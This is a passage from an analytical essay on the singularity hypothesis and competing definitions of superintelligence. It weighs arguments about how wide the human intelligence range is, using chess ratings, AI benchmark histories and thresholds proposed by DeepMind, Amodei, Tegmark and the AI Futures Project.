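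Bostrom made an even stronger assumption than Chalmers. He described the speed of improvement as the design effort going into a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to it, the speed grows with the square of intelligence, and intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. As evidence that recalcitrance falls, he imagined systems doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, since the research needed for each doubling of hardware grew eighteenfold.

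He also warns against extending any curve too far. A well-known 1960 model of accelerating population growth implied an infinite number of people by 2026, but the actual number is about 8 billion.

### Replies to Thorstad

*Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, answers Thorstad and other recent critics. Half of it is empirical and concerns how well research on AI software pays off. In work of this kind the central quantity is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort doubles. In the simplest model, where AI systems do the research and their number rises in proportion to efficiency S, the growth rate is proportional to

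S^(1 − 1/r).

Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the discussion under the announcement, a reader and the co-author agreed that the 90 per cent range for r in linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, runs from 0.82 to 2.42, which includes both outcomes.

Even at the lower end, where r is 0.82, returns diminish much more slowly than in the halving series. The growth rate would still be more than a third of its original value after efficiency had improved a hundredfold. Diminishing returns of the size researchers have measured therefore don't imply a ceiling a fifth above the starting level, although physical limits might impose one at some other level.

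The model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. A commenter objected that identical copies of a system share the same ideas and blind spots, so a company staffed by them would be a "groupthink factory". The co-author replied that copies of an imaginary researcher called Ava could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that hires ever more people has to settle for less talented ones. Both effects seem real, and which is larger probably depends on how many copies there are. Either way, S measures how efficiently software uses computing power, so even a hundredfold increase in S wouldn't establish how far a machine had moved beyond humans on a scale that runs from mice to humans.

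Defenders of the singularity hypothesis have also weakened their claims. Davidson and his co-author distinguish a weak version from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* goes further and calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but maintains that self-improvement could change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety. That could happen with machines only modestly better than people at AI research, which Chalmers would classify as AI+ at most.

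## The human range as a narrow band

Comparisons with mice and snails treat humanity as a single point on the scale. A related picture of superintelligence places two people, a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein, almost next to each other.

### A line from the mouse to beyond Einstein

The picture of human intelligence as a narrow band comes from Yudkowsky's lectures. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he draws two lines. The first shows the range of intelligence we meet in everyday life, from the village idiot to Einstein. The second has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near its left end and continues far to the right, where Yudkowsky would place a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet.

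When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". The objection left Yudkowsky speechless. He attributed the disagreement to science fiction, which had introduced him to Jupiter Brains at age twelve, though he conceded that fiction isn't evidence.

Bostrom used a version of the figure in *Superintelligence* and another in a TED talk. In the excerpt put online by CSER, a research centre on existential risk, AI reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work and the level of a chimpanzee after many more. It then reaches the village idiot, and "a few moments later" it is beyond the physicist Ed Witten. This turns distances on the line into times, which works only if AI moves along the line at a fairly steady speed. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) summarises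 the book's version differently, as the claim that the difference between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the one between Einstein and a superintelligence.

The blogger Tim Urban pictured intelligence as a staircase rather than a line. In a passage quoted in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), he writes that we could never comprehend what a machine just two steps above us can do. To a machine on the second-highest step, we would be like ants. All humans share one step, so the human range has no width in this picture.

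Urban also gave numbers for the gap. *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* quotes his story of a computer that comes to understand the world as well as a four-year-old. Within an hour it unifies the main theories of physics, and 90 minutes later it is "170,000 times more intelligent than a human". Urban adds that we have no word for an IQ of 12,952.

These two numbers are inconsistent. If one could multiply IQs, 170,000 times the average would be an IQ of 17 million, while 12,952 would be only about 130 times the average. An IQ of 12,952 would be 857 standard deviations above the mean, far beyond anything a test has measured. If the machine began the last 90 minutes at human level, its intelligence would also have to double about every five minutes. Urban probably chose both numbers because they sound precise and absurdly large.

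### Close together, with room above

The line combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that humans lie close together in intelligence compared with their distance from other animals. The second is that there is a lot of room above Einstein.

In a passage that Brundage quotes, Bengio suggests that a wall of difficulty could explain why whales and elephants, with their bigger brains, aren't superintelligent. If he is right, humans would be close together near the top of what is possible, and we might get computers that are as smart as humans but simply have faster access to much more knowledge. It is also possible that people differ enormously from one another and that machines might still far surpass all of them.

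The usual argument that intelligence can exceed the human range is that the human level is not a natural stopping point. According to *Plenty of room above us*, that level depends on accidents of evolution, such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can fit through a primate's birth canal. Computers have neither limit. This is a good reason to think that minds more intelligent than Einstein's are possible, but it does not show how much more intelligent they could be.

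There is more evidence about how close together humans are in intelligence, much of it collected by AI Impacts. Its *The range of human intelligence* concludes that the human range seems large relative to the space below it, and takes no position on the space above.

### One design for every brain

Yudkowsky draws the two people so close together because their brains have the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein has at most some minor genetic "engine tweaks". But a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and arguably a prefrontal cortex, so sharing these parts doesn't establish that two minds are close in ability.

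AI Impacts gives several examples of nearly identical designs that perform very differently. The best runners run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, though their legs are much the same. In a more extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain often has almost the same architecture as a healthy one.

Harmful mutations may explain why similar brains perform so differently. Each generation adds new ones, which natural selection removes only gradually, so most people carry some that impair their thinking. AI Impacts points out that breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. On this account, people would vary a great deal in ability whether or not it is easy to build something better than the best human brain.

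Human brains also vary substantially in size. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Alexander, 2017) cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That range of 450 is nearly as large as the gap of 550 between the smallest of these brains and a large chimpanzee's. Brain size is a weak measure of intelligence, since elephants have larger brains than humans, but it doesn't support placing people so close together on a scale of intelligence.

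### Fifty million years and five million

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had earlier defended the narrow band with an argument from evolutionary time. He writes in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) that getting from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees took evolution about 50 million years and required redesigning several brain structures. He adds that getting from chimpanzees to humans took only about 5 million years and very minor changes, and that getting from an average person to Einstein took no evolution at all, because people like Einstein appear through random variation.

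Alexander used the argument to correct a scale he had invented. On his first scale, which resembles IQ, Einstein is far ahead of everyone else. He called the timeline it produces "ridiculous" from an evolutionary perspective and proposed a second scale, on which the village idiot is only 10 points behind Einstein. A year later he suggested a third, "Zoological IQ", because data on the history of AI had made him doubt the second.

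| Alexander's scale | Rat or mouse | Chimpanzee | Village idiot | Average person | Einstein | Years from village idiot to Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2016) | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 200 | 70 |
| Second (2016) | 30 | 60 | 90 | 98 | 100 | 5 |
| Third (2017) | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 75 |

The last column assumes that AI gains two points a year, as Alexander did for the first two scales. The third scale is almost the same as the first, and all three describe the same animals and people. The choice of scale also affects how impressive a superintelligence is. Alexander counts a machine as superintelligent once it is as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot. On the second scale, that is a lead of only 10 points, a seventh of the distance from a rat to Einstein.

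The argument works only if evolutionary time measures distance in ability, which it doesn't. Humans and today's chimpanzees share an ancestor, and both lines have been evolving for the same length of time since they separated. In that time our line acquired language and science, while the abilities of the chimpanzee line changed much less.

Alexander later used whales as an example of how quickly evolution can produce a large change. He says they developed from a horse-like ancestor in a couple of million years. The difference in size between two kinds of blue whale is now greater than the difference between a bacterium and an elephant. He suggests that humans may be to brainpower what whales are to size. If so, most of the scale of intelligence could have evolved in the 5 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

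Genetic difference is also a poor measure of difference in intelligence. *How Smart Are Humans?* considers the hypothesis that humans are only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps 1.5 times, but have an innate ability for complex language that other species lack. Language lets people exchange ideas and build up knowledge over generations, which could account for most of our advantage. A small genetic change would then have greatly expanded what humans can do while making each person only somewhat more intelligent.

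The years and genes separating chimpanzees from people might measure difficulty. AI Impacts distinguishes performance from the effort needed to build a machine that performs at that level. If it took few evolutionary changes to get from a chimpanzee to a person, engineers might need few as well. That would help predict how fast AI will progress, which was Alexander's subject, but the size of the gap is a matter of performance.

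### How the scale changes the width

Suppose that a mouse scores 1, a weak human 100, the best human 200 and a superintelligent machine 10,000. On an ordinary linear scale, the human range takes up 100 of 9,999 points, or 1 per cent of the line. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, it takes up

log(200 ÷ 100) ÷ log(10,000 ÷ 1) = 0.301 ÷ 4 = 7.5 per cent.

The human range looks narrow on both scales, mainly because the machine is so far from it. Without the machine, the human range looks very different on the two scales.

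| | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Human range as a share of the whole line | 1% | 7.5% |
| Human range as a share of the distance from mouse to best human | 50% | 13% |
| Distance from best human to machine as a share of the whole line | 98% | 42% |

The linear scale supports the claim that there is a lot of room above us, but it puts the weak human halfway between the mouse and the best human, about where Hofstadter might have put him. The logarithmic scale puts the two people closer together, as Yudkowsky drew them, but it also puts the machine much closer to Einstein. Neither scale therefore supports both parts of Yudkowsky's picture. The machine's score of 10,000 is also an assumption. If it were 400, the human range would fill a quarter of the linear scale.

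The problem also arises with real measurements. The encephalisation quotient compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, and Alexander gives values of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between chimpanzees and mice is larger than the gap between humans and chimpanzees if measured as a ratio (5 times versus 3 times), but smaller if measured by subtraction (2 units versus 5 units). Alexander didn't know which comparison to use.

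Learning speed is a better test, because one can count how many attempts an animal or person needs. A participant in the forum discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* found a 1960s experiment in which subjects learned to pick the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The children needed 622 more trials than the best humans and 710 fewer than the monkeys, so the two gaps are similar. As a ratio, though, the first gap is larger, because the best humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the children, who learned only 1.9 times as fast as the monkeys. Neither comparison fits a scale on which all humans are very close together. But this is a single old study, and the human range would surely be narrower without small children.

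Another participant cites evidence for a narrow range from 1935 work by the psychologist David Wechsler, who compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities with a true zero, including physical ones such as running. The best were usually only two or three times as good as the worst. AI Impacts, however, cites a 1957 study of research laboratories whose most productive scientists often achieved at least ten times as much as their least productive.

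Both findings could be right because complex work multiplies small advantages. Suppose a research project has six stages, and one scientist is 1.5 times as good as another at each. If the advantages multiply, she will produce 1.5⁶, or about 11, times as much. A narrow range of basic abilities can therefore produce a wide range of achievements, and people who talk about superintelligence usually care about the achievements.

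Training complicates all such comparisons. A thousand years ago the average person couldn't write or do arithmetic, and schools changed that without changing the design of the brain. People remember general relativity because it was at the limit of what anyone could do, so inventing it would be out of reach for the average person even if the human range were very narrow. The post that opened the discussion therefore argues in a circle when it says the range must be wide because the average person couldn't have invented general relativity.

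### Chess

The Elo scale rates both human and computer chess players. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a beginner has an Elo rating of about 800 and an average player about 1,500. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2,882, in 2014. The best engine was rated 3,558 in July 2020.

The human range therefore covers 2,082 points, and the best engine is 676 points above the top of that range. Human players thus span about three-quarters of the distance from beginner to engine. Even if an engine led Carlsen's record by 1,000 points, they would still span two-thirds of it. In Elo points, the best engine is about as far above the strongest human ever as an average player is above a beginner.

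But a lead of 676 points is decisive in practice. The expected score of the stronger player, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead/400)),

which gives 98 per cent for a lead of 676 and 99 per cent for a lead of 800. Improving from 800 points ahead to infinitely far ahead would add only one more point in every hundred games. So a machine can be a small distance above the best human on the scale and still beat that person almost every time.

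Converting Elo points back into odds, which rise tenfold every 400 points, also makes the human range in chess look very narrow. If a beginner counts as 1, Carlsen's record rating converts to about 160,000 and the engine's to 7.9 million. The human range then fills about 2 per cent of the line from beginner to engine, instead of 75 per cent. No one has tested such odds, since a beginner would have to play Carlsen hundreds of thousands of times. Yudkowsky and Hofstadter could each use the same ratings to draw the line they preferred.

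Chess is of little use for measuring the distance from animals to humans, because mice can't play it. Alexander suspects that the worst human players are close to the worst possible. He compares the brain to a powerful computer that can run only the game Minecraft. A calculator built out of Minecraft blocks on that computer does only a few operations a second. Human brains may have evolved for tasks such as swinging through trees, so most people can use only a little of their brain's power for chess, and good players use more of it. This would make the human range in chess much wider than the human range in general intelligence.

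### How long AI took to cross the range

If humans were close together in intelligence, one might expect AI to go from the level of a weak human to beyond the best very quickly. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has collected data on how long this took. AI Impacts (2020) gives the figures for draughts, the strategy video game StarCraft, and image classification on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

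| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner | Above the best human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained human | Trained human | 3 years |
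| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% of problems, July 2025 | 97.6% of problems, September 2026 | 14 months |

The chess figure ends in 2006 rather than 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall. In 2006 the program Rybka reached a rating of 2,902, higher than any human before or since. The rating for 1957 is only an estimate, but *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives 1,631 for the best program in 1984. Chess programs therefore gained about 31 points a year from 1957 to 1984, 58 a year from then until 2006, and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. Bostrom said in his TED talk that AI would "swoosh right by" the human level without stopping. Chess programs didn't stop there, but they passed it gradually.

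The history of Go can support either side. Alexander's 2016 argument emphasised the final months. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, measures from human beginners, whom programs had overtaken by 1987, and finds that crossing the human range took more than 30 years. Alexander found her data "very convincing" and proposed his third scale to account for it.

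FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, looks like much stronger evidence for a narrow band. When Tier 4, the hardest set, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Between the two results, Epoch AI cut the tier from 50 problems to 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). But these corrections can't account for most of the increase.

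The more important difference is that the FrontierMath measurements start with a model already far ahead of the average person. It solved 5 per cent of Tier 4 problems, and most people couldn't solve one. The FrontierMath period therefore corresponds to only the last six months of the 30 years Go programs took to get from beginner to champion. A fair comparison with chess would start when programs first matched a beginner at written mathematics problems. The progress over 14 months is still remarkable, because many mathematicians would place their whole profession between the first and last scores.

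### Width, speed and money

The time AI takes to cross the human range equals the width of the range divided by the speed of progress. A crossing can be fast because the range is narrow or because developers spent a lot of money to speed up progress, and we can't determine which from the time alone.

Grace (2015) reports in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubles. At that rate, crossing 2,082 points by hardware alone would take between 35 and 69 doublings. Using the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, she very roughly estimates that human brains gain 300 points per doubling in size, in which case seven doublings would be enough.

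| Elo points per doubling | Doublings to cross the human range | Years at one doubling every two years | Years at tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (chess programs, low) | 69 | 139 | 21 |
| 60 (chess programs, high) | 35 | 69 | 10 |
| 300 (Grace's guess for brains) | 7 | 14 | 2 |

The last column uses the Google DeepMind researchers' estimate for the growth of effective compute, not hardware alone. The table is not a forecast, particularly in its last row, since a correlation between brain size and intelligence doesn't show what doubling a brain would do. Still, the time needed to cross the human range varies from 2 to 139 years, although the range is 2,082 points wide in every row.

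Real chess programs took 49 years partly because programmers improved the software too. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tests versions of the engine Stockfish and attributes 30 to 50 per cent of recent progress to computing power and the rest to better algorithms. Computing power and algorithms both depend on investment. Hobbyists and small research groups wrote the programs for most of the history of computer Go, and the last big improvement came after Google bought DeepMind for $400 million.

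Investment in AI has grown so much since the days of computer chess that the 14 months of FrontierMath can't be compared directly with 14 months of chess. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute increased about 15-fold over the FrontierMath period, or nearly four doublings. At one doubling every two years, the same increase would have taken almost eight years.

Grace thought general AI might cross the human range faster than these games suggest if the methods people use to think improve more with hardware than chess programs do, or if progress comes from better algorithms and more data. But she saw no clear reason why a more general method should progress faster than a specialised one. AI Impacts adds that past crossings would be a poor guide if machines began to improve themselves.

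A comment under her article raises a different doubt about the data, which is that the gap between a beginner and a champion at chess may come mostly from years of practice rather than general intelligence. Developers of language models similarly distinguish training a model on a vast range of text from then tuning it for one task. If practice accounts for most of the human range in chess, the 49-year figure measures how long programmers took to match the effects of practice, and the range of general intelligence could still be narrow.

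Uneven abilities could also make machines slow to cross the human range. In 2017 Alexander thought self-driving cars already had better reflexes than people but coped worse with ice or animals on the road, so their overall performance fell somewhere between that of bad and good drivers. Similarly, after Deep Blue's victory people still played some parts of chess better, and for a long time a person and a computer together could beat either alone. A machine with uneven abilities may spend decades in the human range on average, even if it crosses the range quickly in each skill. Alexander still found it surprising that such different strengths and weaknesses so often averaged out within the human range.

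## Superintelligence measured against organisations and all of humanity

Under several recent definitions, a machine is superintelligent if it outperforms a particular group of people at a particular kind of work, rather than if it ranks high enough on a scale of intelligence from mouse to Einstein. This could be tested, at least in principle. The definitions differ on which group the machine must outperform, and only some specify by how much.

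### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

The most detailed comparison is in Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*. Genewein and colleagues first describe superintelligence (ASI) loosely, as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. At a minimum, they say, it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology and learning available in 2010. A group of that size is comparable to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The system should also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", so it would have at most a year.

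Genewein and colleagues fix the available technology at its 2010 level because people with better tools and textbooks can do more, so a threshold based on human performance would otherwise keep moving. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues think ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to do that. They seem to be right, since sixteen years of actual progress from 2010, with enormous investment, have not produced a machine that clearly meets their definition.

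Fixing the year also gives the AI an advantage that has little to do with intelligence. For example, nobody had used CRISPR to edit genes in 2010. An AI trained on today's literature can describe the method in seconds, using knowledge it got from people, while experts with the textbooks of 2010 might need years to discover it. But the AI has to outperform the experts at virtually all tasks, and many of those don't depend on anything discovered since 2010.

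Genewein and colleagues also allow an ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. A million copies of a very good expert might therefore meet the threshold if they were well organised, even if no copy was better than the best people in the human group being compared. Because the threshold combines speed, number and quality, a machine could meet it through any of the three.

The full test would require hiring 10,000 experts and denying them every tool invented since 2010, so it will never take place. The closest substitute is a problem that people have failed to solve for a long time. The Riemann Hypothesis had been open for 167 years when Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in about six weeks. However, it is only one problem, tens of thousands of mathematicians had never worked on it together, and Alpöge steered the project.

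Genewein and colleagues considered a second definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under this one, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans:

score(machine) ≈ score(machine + humans).

This standard has the advantage that it doesn't require specifying a year, a number of people or a speed. It is also harder to meet than outperforming people. For a long time after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, a chess player and a computer together could still beat either alone, so human help remained useful.

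They rejected this definition partly because the bar might be much too high if people can use AI to extend their own abilities far into the range of superintelligence. They also thought it would mislead readers into believing that people had no role left, when people would still have to direct the machine towards results they find worthwhile. The definition also doesn't measure how far a machine surpasses human ability. A program that plays perfect noughts and crosses gains nothing from a human partner, but a careful child can play just as well.

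### Two hundred million hours

DeepMind's threshold can be converted into hours of work and compared with what AI models do now. If 10,000 people each work 2,000 hours a year, then

10,000 people × 10 years × 2,000 hours = 2 × 10⁸ hours.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Dividing 2 × 10⁸ by 16 gives 12.5 million, or between 23 and 24 doublings.

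DeepMind's threshold includes the word "reliably", and succeeding half the time is not reliable. For tasks that the same model completes 80 per cent of the time, the horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Using that horizon raises the factor to about 65 million.

But these divisions compare the total labour of a whole group (200 million hours) with the length of one task for one person (16 hours).

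| Work | Hours | Multiple of 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One task at the edge of the model's horizon | 16 | 1 |
| Four engineers for a year | 8,000 | 500 |
| One expert for ten years | 20,000 | 1,250 |
| 10,000 experts for ten years | 200,000,000 | 12,500,000 |

Each member of DeepMind's hypothetical group of experts works for at most 20,000 hours, which is 1,250 times the model's horizon. The remaining factor of 10,000 is just the number of people. Today, a company with enough chips can run 10,000 copies of a model, but it can't make them work together as well as the hypothetical experts would.

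Long projects are also difficult because mistakes accumulate. Suppose one expert's ten years of work consisted of 1,250 tasks of 16 hours, each depending on the one before, and the model had a 50% chance of completing each task correctly. Its chance of completing all of them without a mistake would be about one in 10³⁷⁶. The odds are better in real projects, because people and machines can check their work and try again.

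The translation of Bun shows how much checking helps. Sumner estimated it would have taken a small team a year, or about 8,000 hours for four engineers, and Claude did it in 11 days. Those 8,000 hours are 500 times the 16-hour time horizon METR reported the same month. Sumner could divide the work among up to 64 copies of Claude and use a million existing checks to catch their mistakes. A research field working on an unsolved problem has no comparable test suite, so the same method might fail there long before it reached 200 million hours of work.

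The time horizon may also be the wrong measure of a lead over humans. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, predicts that horizons will eventually become infinite, because some future system will outperform people at tasks of every length. Such a system might be only slightly better than a person at each length, so an infinite horizon would show that it had surpassed individual people but not whether it could outperform 10,000 of them.

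Measuring will also become impractical well before then. METR has to build the tasks and time people doing them, and the cost rises steeply with task length. Timing a person on a 20,000-hour task would take ten years of full-time work. One of the forecasters worries that METR will have more or less given up by 2027.

### A country of geniuses and all 8 billion people

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which millions of copies of a model can run at once, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. DeepMind's test specifies the people a machine must outperform, so one can ask whether the system Amodei describes would pass it.

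The country easily has enough labour. A million copies at 10 times human speed do as much thinking as 10 million people. DeepMind's smallest group puts in 100,000 years of work (10,000 people for ten years). The country could match that in less than four days if the work divided into a million independent parts, but no project of that size does. If the copies had to do the work in the same order as the experts, ten years of it would take one year at 10 times human speed, which just meets DeepMind's time limit. At 100 times human speed it would take about five weeks. Experiments would slow this down. If more than one of the ten years were unavoidable waiting, even an instant thinker would miss the limit.

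So Amodei's country would probably qualify if its inhabitants cooperated well, mainly because of the speed-up and the number of copies. He made a weaker claim in Davos in 2025, when he said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. This claim compares AI with individual people and allows a few of them to remain better, so a system could meet this standard and still be less capable than an ordinary research institute.

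At the other extreme, Tegmark told CBS News that an AI, or cluster of AIs, smarter than all 8 billion people together "would certainly count" as superintelligence. He gave this as a clear case, so a less intelligent machine might also count. According to Gizmodo, Musk predicted an AI more intelligent than any single human within about a year, and said that we will "100%" have one that exceeds the intelligence of all humans.

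Tegmark compares superintelligence with all of humanity, which has 800,000 times as many people as a group of 10,000 experts. How much harder humanity is to beat depends on what "together" means. If the task is to sort eight billion photographs, each person can sort one, and humanity sorts 800,000 times as many as the experts could in the same time. In chess, extra people hardly help. In 1999, Kasparov won an internet game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move.

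In a footnote, Genewein and colleagues define their collective as the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". It therefore leaves out people who would hinder the work. On this reading, Tegmark's 8 billion and this collective may be almost equally hard to beat at tasks where a good team doesn't benefit from more members, though Tegmark's 8 billion are much harder to beat at tasks that consist of a huge amount of separate work.

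Humanity has never devoted itself to a single problem. "Smarter than all of humanity" could mean better than what people could achieve if they all worked together on one problem, or better than what they have achieved so far, which is a much lower standard.

### Twice the lead of the best humans

The AI Futures Project, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo leads, returns to individuals but requires a definite margin. It starts from how far the best humans are ahead of the median professional. An ASI must be ahead of the best humans by a gap "2x greater" than that, in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Read literally, "2x greater" could mean three times as large. A footnote on a related milestone gives a formula, however, which makes it twice as large. Applied to ASI, it says that

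s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median professional)],

where s is ability in standard deviations. This is the only definition among those discussed here that uses the human range as a unit of length.

Chess is a convenient example because its ratings are numerical. Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882 Elo points. Suppose the median professional has a rating of 2,500, the usual minimum for the title of grandmaster. Carlsen's lead is then 382 points, and a superintelligent chess program needs

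2,882 + 2 × 382 = 3,646.

The best engine of July 2020, at 3,558, would have fallen 88 points short, although it would have beaten Carlsen almost every time.

| Assumed rating of the median professional | Carlsen's lead | Rating a superintelligence needs | Did the best engine of 2020 qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 282 | 3,446 | Yes |
| 2,500 | 382 | 3,646 | No |
| 2,000 | 882 | 4,646 | No |
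| 1,500 | 1,382 | 5,646 | No |

The answer changes at a median professional rating of 2,544. Whether the engine was superintelligent at chess therefore depends on how strong the median professional is, even though that has no bearing on how well the engine or Carlsen plays. The weaker the median professional is, the higher the engine's rating must be to qualify.

The AI Futures Project noticed this problem and standardised the median. Its "median professional" is the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained professionally for the task. This makes fields more comparable, but nobody has measured how well such a person would play chess. I expect a rating well below 2,500, because most people would not become grandmasters even with good training. If the rating were 2,000, the threshold would be 4,646, more than 1,000 points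 above the engine of 2020. A rating that high may be impossible, because even a perfect player can only draw against an opponent who makes no serious mistakes.

These calculations use Elo points and agree with the formula only if ratings follow a normal curve. Measuring the gaps instead by the odds of winning, which rise tenfold every 400 points, puts the threshold at only about 3,060 for a median of 2,500. The AI Futures Project avoids choosing between points and odds by using ranks. It finds the share of professionals the AI would outperform, then uses a normal curve to convert that share into standard deviations.

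An AI better than every professional outperforms 100 per cent of them, and the curve gives no finite value for 100 per cent. The forecasters therefore imagine an unlimited supply of professionals, for example from parallel Earths. If the best of 1,000 professionals is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, an ASI has to be 9.3 above it. Roughly one professional in 10²⁰ would be that good, so finding one would mean searching 10¹⁷ Earths with 1,000 professionals each. An IQ of 1,000 has the same problem in a more severe form. And if human brains have a hard limit, a machine only just above it would have no equal on any Earth, and the formula would give it an infinite lead.

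Still, a serious attempt at a number, such as this definition, can look modest beside the more colourful ones. If the comparison were between an average person, with an IQ of 100, and the best of 8 billion, with an IQ of about 195, the machine would need an IQ of 385, whereas Urban's story mentions one of 12,952.

The AI Futures Project also requires that the AI, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States at the required level. Someone could check whether the jobs had been automated, but checking the level would be harder, because most jobs have no rating on which to measure twice the lead of the best person. The forecasters describe the AI here as "qualitatively" that far ahead.

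### Scales that stop at the human level

Most schemes for tracking AI avoid units of this kind and count how many people a system beats. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out the Levels of AGI, a ranking whose top level, "superhuman", means beating everyone. It compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a comparison of English essays would exclude people who can't read English. It defines a general system at the top level as artificial superintelligence (ASI).

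Among narrow systems, Morris and colleagues put the chess computer Deep Blue at the 99th percentile and the modern engine Stockfish at the superhuman level, which is the highest. That level would include both Rybka, which in 2006 was rated 20 points above the human record, and the engine of 2020, which was rated 676 points above it, even though the later engine would be expected to take about 98 per cent of the points in games between them. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might also have skills no human has, such as communicating with animals. That would also count as outperforming everyone, but the scheme doesn't measure by how much.

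A newer proposal from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), has the same limit. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would give the same tasks to a system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what percentage of the sample the system beats on each. The most demanding profile they describe in detail is the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They say one could require the system to match the best person in the sample, but warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

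One reason is that the maximum depends on how many people take the test. If scores follow a normal curve, the best of 1,000 people will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average and the best of a million about 4.9. A machine that scored 4 standard deviations above average would therefore beat everyone in the smaller group but not the best person in the larger one. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

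Other tests stop at an even lower level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores models from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 means the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Ten abilities contribute up to 10 points each. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. The test is good for finding what a model lacks. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which most adults do every day.

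The test by Hendrycks and colleagues was designed to measure the distance still to go before AGI, so a superintelligence would score 100 per cent, the same as a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra couldn't have scored higher in that subject, even though it went on to solve 97.6 per cent of FrontierMath's hardest tier. This ceiling isn't a fault, given the test's purpose, but it means that the rise in scores from 27 to 57 per cent can't continue to 200 or 1,000.

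Even a test with no maximum score needs a rule for how large a lead is enough. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a statistically significant lead over groups of experts. For each family of tasks, the average lead divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the average could vary by chance) must be at least about 2. The scale also requires sustained self-improvement, among other things.

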